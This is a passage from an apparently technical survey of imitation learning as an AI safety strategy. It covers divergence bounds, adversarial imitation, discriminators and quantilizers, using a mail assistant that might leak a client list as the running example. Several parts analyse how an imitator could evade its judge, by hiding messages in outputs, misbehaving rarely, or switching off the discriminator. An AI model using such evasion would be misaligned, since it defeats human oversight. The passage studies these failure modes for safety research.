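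Suppose humans always solve a set of Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't. The distinguisher can detect this by finding an error in the imitator's grid. The imitator's log score is also poor, but that doesn't by itself reveal a failure, because nobody knows how good the score could have been. Now suppose humans submit photos of cat drawings and the imitator submits photos with secret messages hidden in the pixels. The imitator passes because the distinguisher can't detect the messages. According to the page, log scoring doesn't have this problem, presumably because an imitator that always hides a message gives ordinary photos too little probability. But this protection is weaker than it sounds, because an imitator that hides a message in one photo out of a hundred loses only 0.01 nats per photo.

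Samples from the imitator make it possible to catch behavior that no human shows. The distinguisher receives these samples, whereas the log score is computed without them. However, someone or something still has to recognize the behavior.

### From one reply to ten thousand

A theorem about single replies must still give a useful guarantee over a year of replies. KL divergence adds over steps, so limiting the total to 0.01 nats over 10,000 replies allows an average of one millionth of a nat per reply.

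Suppose instead that a theorem bounds the divergence by 0.001 per reply, after every possible history. The total variation bound again rules nothing out over a year. The forward and reverse KL bounds each add up to 10 nats. Forward KL then limits $q$ to 0.99995, and under reverse KL with $p=10^{-9}$, the assistant could leak the list with probability 0.52. For chi-squared, $1+\chi^2$ multiplies across replies, so its bound over the year is $1.001^{10{,}000}$, or about 21,900, which limits $q$ to 0.0047. If every reply is at most 1.001 times as probable under the assistant as under the employee, $q$ is at most 21,900 times $p$, or about 0.00002.

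Harmless habits also use up these allowances. Offering too many phone calls (in 60% of replies, against the employee's 50%) adds 201 nats of reverse KL over the year, nearly ten times the 20.7 at which the bound stops ruling out that a catastrophe is certain under the assistant. Each offer is 1.2 times as probable under the assistant as under the employee, so 25 offers in a row raise the likelihood ratio to 95. To keep the year's reverse KL down to 0.01, the assistant would have to offer calls in no more than about 50.07% of its replies and match everything else the employee does at least as well.

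In principle, one could avoid this by merging outcomes that differ only in harmless details before measuring the divergence, since merging outcomes never raises it. For example, if the summary of a year left out phone calls, the phone-call habit would add nothing to the divergence. But someone would then have to decide in advance which details matter, and strict imitation is appealing partly because it doesn't require that decision.

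The qualifier "after every possible history" also matters for reverse KL, which averages over the assistant's own histories. An assistant's reverse KL per reply may be tiny on archived mail, but the year's total includes its replies after a mistaken refund promise, and the archive contains no such situations.

An average per step can also hide a catastrophe because the damage may take only one reply. If an assistant has a 5.9% chance of leaking the list sometime in the year, that risk contributes 1 nat to the total KL, or 0.0001 nats per reply. If the same total risk is spread over ten years of mail, the average drops to 0.00001 nats, but the clients are no safer. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise people who fine-tune language models to consider total KL rather than KL per token (the word or fragment a model produces at each step).

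### Mimicry as a safety strategy

Around 2015, alignment researchers were arguing about whether a safe AI could simply copy people. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that imitation was already a dominant way to train machines, even if few researchers used the word. Object recognition systems copy the people who label images, and translation systems copy translators.

Paul Christiano's blog on AI control gave arguments for and against building an AI that imitates its user. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a copy of one of the blog's posts, describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that. The argument for its safety is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do," so it won't make an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano thought this more sensible than it first appears and answered some easy objections. If the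 user can't be in the machine's position, she can operate it by remote control. If she isn't skilled enough, the machine can imitate her working with the help of another AI.

As a statement about distributions, the slogan corresponds to a finite reverse KL, with $p=0$ for everything the user would never do. A weaker claim in circulation was that a predictor replacing a system with real human involvement fails catastrophically only if its predictions are inaccurate or the real system would have failed. In this section's terms, $q\le p+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the total variation. Yudkowsky (2015) accepted this claim so long as nothing goes wrong, and gave an example of what could. If the machine simulates asking a human 99 questions and then asks the real human the next one, she hasn't seen the other 99 and may answer differently from someone who has. The $P$ in the inequality is the distribution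 for a human who was there the whole time, but the data may come from a human who wasn't.

Christiano's own objection was that machines can't do everything people can. In his example, a human stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. A robot takes ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail in a way that looks just like the human's failure. According to his post, the best mimic by many natural definitions is a robot that fails every time.

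The robot that best matches the human depends on the divergence, and none of the four singles out the one anyone would want. The human never succeeds slowly, so the reverse KL is infinite unless the robot always fails, in which case it is $\log 20$, or 3.0 nats. Squared Hellinger is also smallest when the robot always fails. The robot can't succeed in three seconds, so forward KL is infinite whatever it does and can't rank the options. Total variation is 0.95 both for a robot that always fails and for one that succeeds slowly 95% of the time, so it doesn't distinguish them.

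If the 5% in the example were accidents that injure someone, the reverse-KL mimic would cause one on every trial, with a reverse KL of 3 nats. Reverse KL guards well against behavior that is foreign to the demonstrator, but poorly against an imitator that amplifies the demonstrator's occasional failures.

*Against mimicry* drew a reply in an online thread, *Just Imitate Humans?*, whose author proposed recording a household of people at a computer, learning their joint policy and running many fast copies of it. Good sequence prediction, the author wrote, minimizes the KL divergence from the human policy to the imitator's, which amounts to proper Bayesian updating. With too little data or a bad approximation, the imitator might fail as the robot does, but it would learn whatever human abilities it could. This defense of forward KL works where the imitator can at least roughly reproduce the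 human. The block-stacking robot can't, and in its case forward KL is infinite for every policy.

Another participant objected that an imitator accurate enough to be safe is a much smaller target than a generally capable AI, and so would probably arrive later. A predictor can't easily distinguish the parts of a person that matter, so it models memories, moods and typing errors as well as values. The phone-call arithmetic supports this objection, because a divergence counts all differences alike. The author answered that moderate errors about values would be tolerable, because modeling a human as indifferent to human life would be an extreme error.

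However, log loss reflects the indifference only when the recorded people face a choice that reveals it. Krueger, who took part in the thread, raised a related worry. The author had argued that a Bayesian learner would quickly discard the hypothesis that the humans are ruthless superhuman planners, since the recordings contain no attempts at world domination. Krueger found this a very good argument but imagined that a neural network might suddenly learn to plan, learn the limits of human planning only later, and be dangerous in between.

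The same gap appears in Cohen and Hutter's argument that a program that took over the world would be easy to distinguish from a person. The argument holds if the program would do so reliably. But an imitator that does so with probability 0.01 and otherwise matches the human perfectly has a total variation distance of only 0.01 from the human. An ideal judge who sees one full trajectory, equally likely to come from either, identifies its source correctly 50.5% of the time.

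Some researchers concluded that a small average error was the wrong target. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, listed robust human imitation among eight research topics and said they had in mind guarantees that a system makes zero significant mistakes after a certain period. They noted that being right about 95% of the time is not enough when a single error can be disastrous. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* criticizes most of statistical learning theory for the same reason and turns to KWIK ("knows what it knows"), a framework in which a learner must either predict to within a fixed accuracy or decline and receive the correct answer. For example, a learner with a hundred candidate experts predicts only when all those with a good record roughly agree. The page adds that KWIK guarantees are hard to prove for anything much richer than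 a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

Christiano's fix changes the demonstrator's behavior instead of correcting the imitator's errors. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a game with a human, Hugh, an AI that imitates him, Arthur, and a second AI, Eva, who tries to tell them apart. Hugh must always accomplish the task, but he does it in whatever way makes him look most like Arthur, while Arthur just tries to look like Hugh. In the block-stacking case, Hugh would slow down to ten seconds, so slow successes would be part of the behavior Arthur imitates. The method works only for tasks that both can do in the same way. For example, it can't teach Arthur to cross a room if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl.

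The post gives two reasons to expect safety. First, Hugh is the only player optimizing for any effect on the outside world, and he does so only when deciding how to do the task. Second, Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophe, she will treat it as a sign of Arthur, which gives Arthur an incentive to avoid one. *Just Imitate Humans?* first objected that Arthur would have an incentive to take over the world and switch Eva off, then largely withdrew the point for existing systems of this kind, in which the imitator has no notion that its judge depends on the state of the world. A more ordinary limit is that if Arthur does something catastrophic in one round out of a thousand and is perfect in the rest, Eva has nothing to object to in the other 999.

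## 2016 to 2025: imitators trained against a discriminator

The judge in the game between Hugh, Arthur and Eva was a thought experiment, but machine learning had had a working one since 2014 in the generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one neural network produces samples, such as images, while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the method to behavior.

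Ho and Ermon (2016) wanted to avoid the compounding errors of behavior cloning and the heavy computation of inverse reinforcement learning, which often has to train a new policy for each reward it tries. Their learner practices in the environment without receiving a reward, using a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Unlike DAgger's learner, it never queries the demonstrator.

### Matching how often things happen

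The method compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. Ho and Ermon define the occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. At $\gamma=0.999$ the weights add up to 1,000, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the horizon. Dividing $\rho$ by $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns it into a share of all steps, and the rest of this section uses $\rho$ in this form. For the mail assistant, the state might be the incoming message and the action the reply. The occupancy measure gives, for instance, the share of the year's mail in which a refund request gets a polite refusal.

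If reward depends only on single state-action pairs, two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same expected total reward, whatever the reward function. Ho and Ermon also show that inferring a reward by inverse reinforcement learning and then optimizing it amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's. A learner that only has to imitate the demonstrator can therefore match the measure directly, without inferring a reward.

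Matching it exactly doesn't work with a finite archive, because most of the pairs that the demonstrator would eventually visit are missing from the record, and the learner would have to avoid them all. Earlier methods matched only the averages of a few chosen features, so they could not copy behavior that those features fail to describe. A discriminator takes the place of the hand-picked features. Training repeats three steps:

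1. The imitator acts in the environment with its current policy.
2. The discriminator $g$, a network that gives each pair a number between 0 and 1, takes a training step that pushes its output toward 1 on the imitator's pairs and toward 0 on the demonstrator's.
3. The imitator takes a reinforcement learning step in which each pair costs $\log g(s,a)$. A limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies keeps this step small.

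In the third step the imitator minimizes the cost of an action and everything that follows it, which is its advantage over cloning. If the assistant has wrongly promised a refund, the archive contains no reply to copy, but the assistant can learn through practice that an apology leads back to ordinary exchanges, where the cost is low.

The discriminator's training objective is

$$\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho^I}[\log g(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho^D}[\log(1-g(s,a))].$$

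Suppose a pair makes up a share $x$ of the imitator's steps and $y$ of the demonstrator's. It contributes $x\log g+y\log(1-g)$, which is largest at $g=x/(x+y)$. A perfect discriminator outputs that value for every pair. Substituting it and summing gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho^I\parallel m)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho^D\parallel m)-2\log 2,\qquad m=\tfrac12(\rho^I+\rho^D).$$

The two KL terms sum to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which many authors define with a factor of one half in front. It is zero only when the two occupancy measures are equal, and it can't exceed $2\log 2\approx1.39$. With a perfect discriminator, the imitator minimizes its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the demonstrator. Ho and Ermon's full objective also includes an optional bonus for randomness, which they used on only one task.

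They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a three-dimensional humanoid walk. The demonstrators were programs that had learned the tasks from a reward. On the harder tasks, the imitator almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the humanoid it equaled the demonstrator at every archive size they tried, while cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, moving a simulated arm to a target. Although the imitator generally needed few demonstrations, it needed about as much practice as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the reward. Unlike a walking robot, which can practice in a simulator, the mail assistant would have to practice on clients.

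### Other divergences as training objectives

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, extend the contest to a whole family of measures. An f-divergence has the form

$$D_f=\sum_{s,a}\rho^I(s,a)\,f(u),\qquad u=\frac{\rho^D(s,a)}{\rho^I(s,a)},$$

where $f$ is a convex function. Taking $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the forward KL, $-\log u$ the reverse KL and $\tfrac12|u-1|$ total variation. The discriminator estimates the divergence from samples of both sides, and its output becomes the imitator's reward. Once the discriminator is optimal, the reward for a pair depends only on $u$. The table follows from their formulas, with constants dropped.

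| Divergence | Reward for a pair | Demonstrator does it 100 times as often | Equally often | A millionth as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $u$ | 100 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log(1+u)$ | 4.6 | 0.69 | 0.000001 |
| Reverse KL | $\log u$ | 4.6 | 0 | −13.8 |
| Total variation | $\pm\tfrac12$ | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

When trajectories have a fixed length, only differences within a row affect training. Under forward KL, an imitator earns a large reward for behavior it has neglected, but it loses at most 1, compared with ordinary behavior, for doing something the demonstrator never does. Under Jensen–Shannon, it loses at most 0.69. Only the reverse KL penalty keeps growing as the behavior becomes rarer in the demonstrator relative to the imitator, by 2.3 for each tenfold drop.

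*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* illustrates the effect of the choice of divergence with a driver who avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right the other half. If the imitator can represent this policy exactly, doing so brings every divergence to zero, and the choice hardly matters. If it can represent only a single steering angle plus noise, minimizing forward KL makes it cover both sides, so it centers its steering between them and often hits the tree. Minimizing reverse KL makes it settle on one side.

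If the demonstrator steers left or right of a tree with equal probability, an imitator that always steers left has an infinite forward KL, because it never steers right, and a reverse KL of only $\log 2$, or 0.69. One that goes left 45% of the time, right 45% and into the tree 10% has a forward KL of only 0.105 and an infinite reverse KL, because the demonstrator never hits the tree. In the paper's experiments, imitators trained on reverse KL reproduced only one of the demonstrator's habits, while those trained on forward KL or Jensen–Shannon blended them unsafely.

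This favors reverse KL for a catastrophe that the demonstrator avoids, in agreement with the event inequalities of the previous section. But an imitator that reproduces only a few of the demonstrator's habits may omit a precaution, such as the employee's rare security warnings, with almost no increase in reverse KL.

In practice the choice of objective has mattered less. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) identifies adversarial inverse reinforcement learning as a reverse-KL method and turns it into a forward-KL method by changing only the reward formula. *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation* (2020) compares four objectives on simulated robots with 20 demonstrations each. The two KL objectives gave reportable results only with a cap on the size of each training step, and even after laborious tuning the imitator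 could perform poorly. According to *f-IRL* (2020), adversarial methods have weaker convergence guarantees than methods that compute the gradient of the divergence directly.

Ke and colleagues list further weaknesses of their reverse-KL method. The quantity it minimizes is only a lower bound on the divergence between trajectories, and the ratio that the discriminator must learn can be very complex. If the demonstrator is available for questions, they propose comparing her action probabilities with the imitator's in the situations the imitator reaches. This removes one approximation but still requires her probability of taking actions she may never have taken, which is as hard to estimate as before.

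### A one-in-a-million reply

Suppose the assistant is identical to the employee except that each of its replies has a one in a million chance of leaking the client list, something she would never do. At 10,000 replies a year, it would leak the list about once a century. With a perfect discriminator, the leak adds $10^{-6}\times\log 2$, or about 0.0000007, to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The assistant's phone-call habit adds 0.0101, about 14,600 times as much.

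Reverse KL narrows the gap but does not close it. If the employee has a one-in-a-trillion chance of a leak per reply, the assistant's leaks add about 0.000013 to the reverse KL, and the phone calls add about 1,600 times as much. Any training method that lowers the total will act on the phone calls long before it acts on the leak.

These figures are for a discriminator that has the true frequencies, but in practice it has to estimate them from samples. *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation* collects 50,000 samples in each of 500 training rounds. At one leak per million replies, 95% of such rounds would contain no leak and so give the discriminator no examples of leaks to learn from. A round that did contain a leak would usually have only one among its 50,000 samples.

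The discriminator might still generalize from a single leak to all similar replies, and then the assistant would receive the full penalty for each leak. Even so, under the Jensen–Shannon reward, a reply like the employee's receives 0.69 and a leak receives 0. If the assistant leaks once per million replies, eliminating leaks would raise its average reward per reply by less than 0.000001, a difference that training noise could easily hide.

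### Equal occupancy, different trajectories

Ke and colleagues say we care about the distribution of whole trajectories, but they minimize the divergence between occupancy measures because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon. They prove that the divergence between occupancy measures is never larger than the divergence between trajectory distributions. This inequality can't support a safety guarantee, because a small divergence between occupancy measures doesn't limit the divergence between trajectory distributions.

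A two-step example shows how large the difference can be. A stranger writes to the company twice, asking first for a confidential file and then for the password that opens it. The employee flips a coin to decide which request to grant and always refuses the other, because the file and the password are useless without each other. The assistant flips a coin separately for each request.

| | Request for the file: granted | Request for the file: refused | Request for the password: granted | Request for the password: refused | Both granted |
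|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 25% of steps | 25% | 25% | 25% | never |
| Assistant | 25% of steps | 25% | 25% | 25% | a quarter of the time |

The two occupancy measures are the same, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero and a perfect discriminator outputs one half for every state–action pair. But the total variation distance between the trajectory distributions is 0.5, and the assistant gives the stranger a readable file one time in four.

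Ho and Ermon rely on an older theorem that an occupancy measure determines the policy uniquely. That theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only policies that base each action on the current state alone, and the employee's second answer depends on her first. In a long job where the state description contains little information, most people act like the employee, because they remember what they have already said.

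Putting the whole history into the state removes the ambiguity. The state in which the assistant makes its second choice then depends on whether it sent the file, so the discriminator can learn that granting both requests is a sign of the assistant. But the archive then almost never contains the same state twice, so the discriminator must judge each state by its resemblance to others.

An occupancy measure also averages over all steps, so with histories as states and no discounting, the total variation between trajectory distributions can be up to $H$ times that between occupancy measures. An assistant whose occupancy measure is within 0.0001 of the employee's in total variation could therefore, over 10,000 replies, have a trajectory distribution that doesn't overlap with hers at all.

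Even when the catastrophe is a single state-action pair, its share of the occupancy measure is an average over steps, so it must be multiplied by the number of steps to get an expected count. If leaks have a share of one in a million in the assistant's occupancy measure and a year has 10,000 steps, the expected number of leaks in a year is 0.01.

### Bounds with the horizon counted once

The early theory of these methods concentrated on the horizon. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, prove that if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the two policies' total rewards satisfy

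$$|V(\pi^I)-V(\pi^D)|\;\le\;\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(\rho^I,\rho^D).$$

For behavior cloning, the same gap is at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average total variation between the two policies on the demonstrator's states. At $\gamma=0.999$ and $R_{\max}=1$, an error of 0.001 gives a bound of 2 for the adversarial method and 2,000, the full range of possible values, for behavior cloning.

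The two errors are different quantities, though. The paper also shows that a policy with an average error of 0.001 per state can have an occupancy measure that differs from the demonstrator's by up to 1,000 times that much. Cloning's second factor of the horizon remains as part of the quantity that adversarial training has to make small, which it does by practicing in the environment. Xu, Li and Yu (2020) add in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* that their result doesn't show adversarial imitation to be better overall. In their experiments, it did better than cloning when only three demonstrations were available and the horizon was long, but cloning was competitive when there were many demonstrations.

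### Discriminators of limited size

A real discriminator is a network with a fixed number of parameters, so it can't compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, worked out what it measures instead. For a class $\mathcal G$ of discriminators, the neural-net distance is the largest difference in average output that any of them can achieve:

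$$d_{\mathcal G}(\rho^D,\rho^I)=\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\big|\mathbb{E}_{\rho^D}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^I}[g]\big|.$$

If $\mathcal G$ contained every function with values between 0 and 1, this would be the total variation. For a smaller class it can be far less.

Restricting the discriminator class makes it possible to estimate the distance from samples. Arora and colleagues show that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a high-dimensional Gaussian and a finite sample from it is as large as possible, for any practical number of examples. On finite data, a perfect imitator would therefore get the worst possible score by this measure, while one that memorized the archive would get the best. The neural-net distance avoids this problem because, for a discriminator with $p$ parameters, on the order of $p\log(p/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to estimate it to within $\varepsilon$.

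The same theorem also implies a drawback. If a generator only repeats that many samples drawn from the demonstrator, every discriminator in the class has nearly the same average output on the generator as on the demonstrator. A survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), puts the number of samples at roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$. For a network with 50,000 parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 5 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The demonstrator's range of behavior may be far larger, but no discriminator of that size could detect the difference.

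If an imitator that only repeats the employee's own replies replaces one reply in a hundred with a leak, no discriminator's average output changes by more than 0.01, so the neural-net distance is still at most 0.11. The distance can also be zero while the imitator misbehaves in every reply. This happens in Arbital's example of photos with secret messages in the pixels if no discriminator in the class can decode the messages. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a small distance may mean that the distributions are close, or only that the discriminators are too weak to find the difference.

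*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* gives the extreme case. If the class contains only constant functions, the distance between any two policies is zero. Such a discriminator certifies every imitator, including one that leaks the client list in each reply. To exclude this, the paper's main theorem assumes that the true reward $r$ is a weighted sum of discriminators, plus a constant. The "compatible coefficient" $\|r\|_{\mathcal G}$ is the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, with which this is possible. With high probability,

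$$V(\pi^D)-V(\pi^I)\;\le\;\frac{\|r\|_{\mathcal G}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{approximation}+\text{estimation}+\text{optimization}\big).$$

The three errors come from the limits of the policy class, from having finitely many samples, and from imperfect training.

Setting $r$ to $-1$ for a leak and 0 for everything else makes the theorem's left side the expected number of extra leaks from the assistant. If some discriminator detects leaks perfectly, the coefficient is 1. If the best available discriminator's output is only 0.001 higher for a leak than for any other reply, the coefficient can be 1,000. If no weighted sum of discriminators isolates leaks, the theorem gives no limit.

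Even with a coefficient of 1, the limit is loose. Setting $\gamma=0.9999$ makes the effective horizon 10,000 replies, so a total error of 0.001 allows ten extra leaks a year. For discriminators with outputs up to 1, part of the estimation error is $12\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/m}$. Here $m$ is the number of recorded pairs and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Reducing that part alone to 0.001 at $\delta=0.05$ takes 531 million of the employee's replies, or 53,000 years of work.

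This calculation treats the recorded pairs as independent, which successive replies are not. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove a similar theorem for dependent data. They measure the distance between two policies by the largest gap in long-run average reward over a class of rewards $\mathcal R$, so the reward plays the discriminator's part. With $n$ trajectories of $T$ steps, the distance exceeds the best achievable by an amount of order

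$$\sqrt{\frac{\zeta\,\log\mathcal N(\mathcal R)}{nT}},$$

plus the optimization error. $\mathcal N(\mathcal R)$ counts how many essentially different rewards the class contains, and $\zeta$ measures how long the past keeps its influence. If the influence of a reply fades by a factor of about 2.7 every hundred replies, $\zeta$ is around 1,200 (taking the other constants as 1 and a 5% chance of failure). A year of mail then counts as only about eight independent observations.

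The theorem therefore assumes that the effects of the past fade exponentially fast, which isn't true of a ruined reputation. The long-run average is also a problem, because a one-time event has no weight in it, however bad the event is, unless it changes what comes afterward.

Chen and colleagues also describe the trade-off that limits all these results. A simpler class of rewards needs less data but exposes fewer differences between policies, so two quite different policies can have a small distance. They prove that for one simple kind of reward function, the usual alternating training converges to a stationary point, where small adjustments bring no further improvement, but the distance there isn't guaranteed to be small.

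*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) gives a more favorable result. It proves that if weighted sums of discriminators can approximate every bounded continuous function, the distance is zero only when the distributions are identical. It also proves that several methods in use already meet this condition with a discriminator class small enough to learn from samples. But the result covers only a distance of exactly zero. When the distance is small but positive, the weights needed to isolate a leak may be enormous, and the compatible coefficient measures those weights.

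### The second-order guarantee of 2025

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove one of the sharpest results for these methods. Their imitator learns both a model of the environment and a reward. In each round it runs its current policy once, then picks a reward that separates its past behavior from the demonstrator's. It keeps every environment model that fits the observations nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and plans for the new reward using whichever of these models predicts the highest return. The final imitator picks one of the $K$ policies from training at random and follows it for a whole trajectory.

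The theorem assumes that every reward in the class $\mathcal R$ adds up to between 0 and 1 over any trajectory. It also assumes realizability three times over, for the true reward, the optimal policy and the environment. The last of these is a heavy assumption for mail. A cloned assistant needs no model of the clients, whereas this one must have an exact model of them among its candidates. (Later work uses a similar contest between two players for demonstrators that the learner can't represent, and a later section covers it.)

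Under these assumptions, the imitator's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $\varepsilon$, with high probability and for every reward in the class, if the number of demonstrated trajectories is about

$$N\approx\frac{\sigma_D^2\,\log|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\sigma_D^2$ is the largest variance of the demonstrator's total reward under any reward in the class. The guarantee is "second-order" because it depends on this variance. The horizon enters only through logarithms.

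For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a class of about 500 million rewards, whose logarithm is 20, the formula gives 52,000 trajectories at the maximum variance of 0.25 and 2,000 at zero variance. The number of practice trajectories follows a similar formula, with an extra factor for how hard the environment is to explore. Li and colleagues also prove that on some problems every learner needs on the order of $\sigma_D^2/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, and that their method's use of practice is close to the best possible when demonstrations are scarce.

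The number of demonstrations the adversarial method needs depends on the variety of possible rewards, whereas for cloning it depends on the variety of possible policies. This helps the adversarial method when the demonstrator's reward is simpler than her policy. Cloning has the advantage when a predictable demonstrator acts in an unpredictable environment. It then needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, against $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the adversarial method, because it only has to match her actions, while an estimate of her occupancy measure is also affected by the environment's randomness. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) reduces the practice needed for planning to order $1/\varepsilon$, though with a factor of $H^5$ and further assumptions about the class of value functions.

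In a test with 64 demonstrations on a simulated humanoid, the new method scored 5,816, compared with 5,885 for the demonstrator, 1,614 for Ho and Ermon's method and 343 for cloning. On two easier tasks, the new method did about as well as the best alternative.

The theorem bounds how much less reward the imitator earns than the demonstrator, not the distance between their trajectory distributions. An imitator may earn more than the demonstrator by means she would never use. Li and colleagues note that if the class contains a single reward, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations. Nothing then keeps the imitator close to the demonstrator. To keep it close, the class must contain rewards for avoiding things as well as for doing them.

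Suppose it contains a reward that equals 1 for a trajectory without a leak and 0 otherwise. Then the assistant's chance of a leak is at most the employee's plus $\varepsilon$, the same form of limit that total variation gives. For an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million and a class of the same size as before, the term without the variance alone requires about 20 million demonstrated trajectories.

Unlike the DAgger guarantee, the theorem covers training, since it bounds the average shortfall over all $K$ policies that the imitator tries. But the total shortfall it allows grows at least like $\sqrt K$. Over 10,000 practice trajectories, it allows on the order of a hundred leaks or more, and the imitator deliberately tries unfamiliar actions because it plans with the most promising model consistent with the data.

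## 2016 to 2024: optimizing a reward while staying close to a perfect imitator

A company that owns a good imitator will soon want it to do better than the person it copies. The usual way is to add a reward and optimize the program to earn more of it. Suppose the imitator is perfect, so that $P$ is exactly the distribution of the employee's year of mail, and only the reward is flawed. The reward counts clients' replies, because interested clients write more, but leaking the client list would also bring in many angry ones. Whether the program stays as safe as the employee depends on the constraint that keeps its behavior close to hers.

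### Sampling from the best hundredth

Jessica Taylor, lead author of the 2016 agenda that listed robust human imitation, proposed a program called a quantilizer. It ranks the employee's possible actions by expected reward and keeps the best ones until their combined probability, given how she behaves, reaches a fraction $f$. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to how likely she is to take each. At $f=1$ it copies her, and as $f$ shrinks it approaches a program that always takes the best action she might conceivably take. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. A rough way to build one with $f=0.01$ is to draw a hundred drafts from the imitator and send the one with the highest reward.

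Each action that is kept becomes $1/f$ times as probable and the others drop to probability zero, so no event can become more than $1/f$ times as likely. Setting $f=0.01$ gives the likelihood-ratio limit of 100 from the earlier table, which raises the probability of a one-in-a-billion leak to at most one in ten million.

The same factor limits expected cost for any nonnegative cost. Unlike the earliest imitation guarantees, this one does not require a cap on the loss, so a disaster may be arbitrarily bad as long as the employee's own expected cost is finite. Taylor also showed that the quantilizer earns the most expected reward among strategies that keep costs this low.

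The quantilizer can also make ordinary faults up to 100 times as common. If the employee is rude in 1% of her replies and rude replies get the most answers, the quantilizer may send only rude replies. It protects only against things she does much less often than $f$.

The quantilizer's guarantee depends on costs being non-negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true value of an action into the reward that the designer wrote down and an unwritten remainder, which averages at least $-k$ under the demonstrator. If the remainder is never positive, it averages at least $-k/f$ under the quantilizer, and no strategy has a better guarantee. But if the employee's average is acceptable only because one of her rare security warnings is extremely valuable, a program that selects for client responses may drop the warnings and keep the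 faults they made up for. Carey proves that if the remainder has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also trained quantilizers on recorded human play in three games with flawed rewards. In video pinball, for example, a program can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Pure optimizers exploited the flaws in all three games, and the quantilizers beat them on the true score. A quantilizer with $f=0.01$ did much better than plain imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. The guarantee covers an ideal quantilizer, and Carey's programs only approximated one by cloning the best recordings.

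### Once a year or at every reply

Carey ranked whole games, so the factor $1/f$ applied once per game. If the mail assistant likewise chose among whole years, its chance of a leak would stay below one in ten million, but it would do only about as well as the employee's best year in a hundred. It would gain far more by quantilizing each reply separately, but the factor would then apply at every reply, and after five replies the likelihood ratio could reach $100^5$, or ten billion.

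How much quantilizing raises the risk of a leak depends on how the leak happens. Suppose a single reply is enough, and the employee sends it with probability $10^{-13}$ each time, regardless of earlier replies. Quantilizing every reply raises this to at most $10^{-11}$, or $10^{-7}$ over 10,000 replies, the same as before. Suppose instead that a leak takes five particular replies in a row, and she would send each with probability 1 in 63. Her chance of sending all five is again about one in a billion. But each reply's probability is above the 1% that the quantilizer keeps, so if these replies earn the most reward, it sends all five with certainty.

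MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to decisions over many steps and replaces the unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward. A computer can find the resulting policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. The method generalizes repeated games in which costs are independent between rounds. In a repeated game, that assumption excludes the five-reply leak, where the last reply does harm only because of the four before it.

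### The exponential formula

Developers of language models more often use a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person prefers, and then train the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\parallel P).$$

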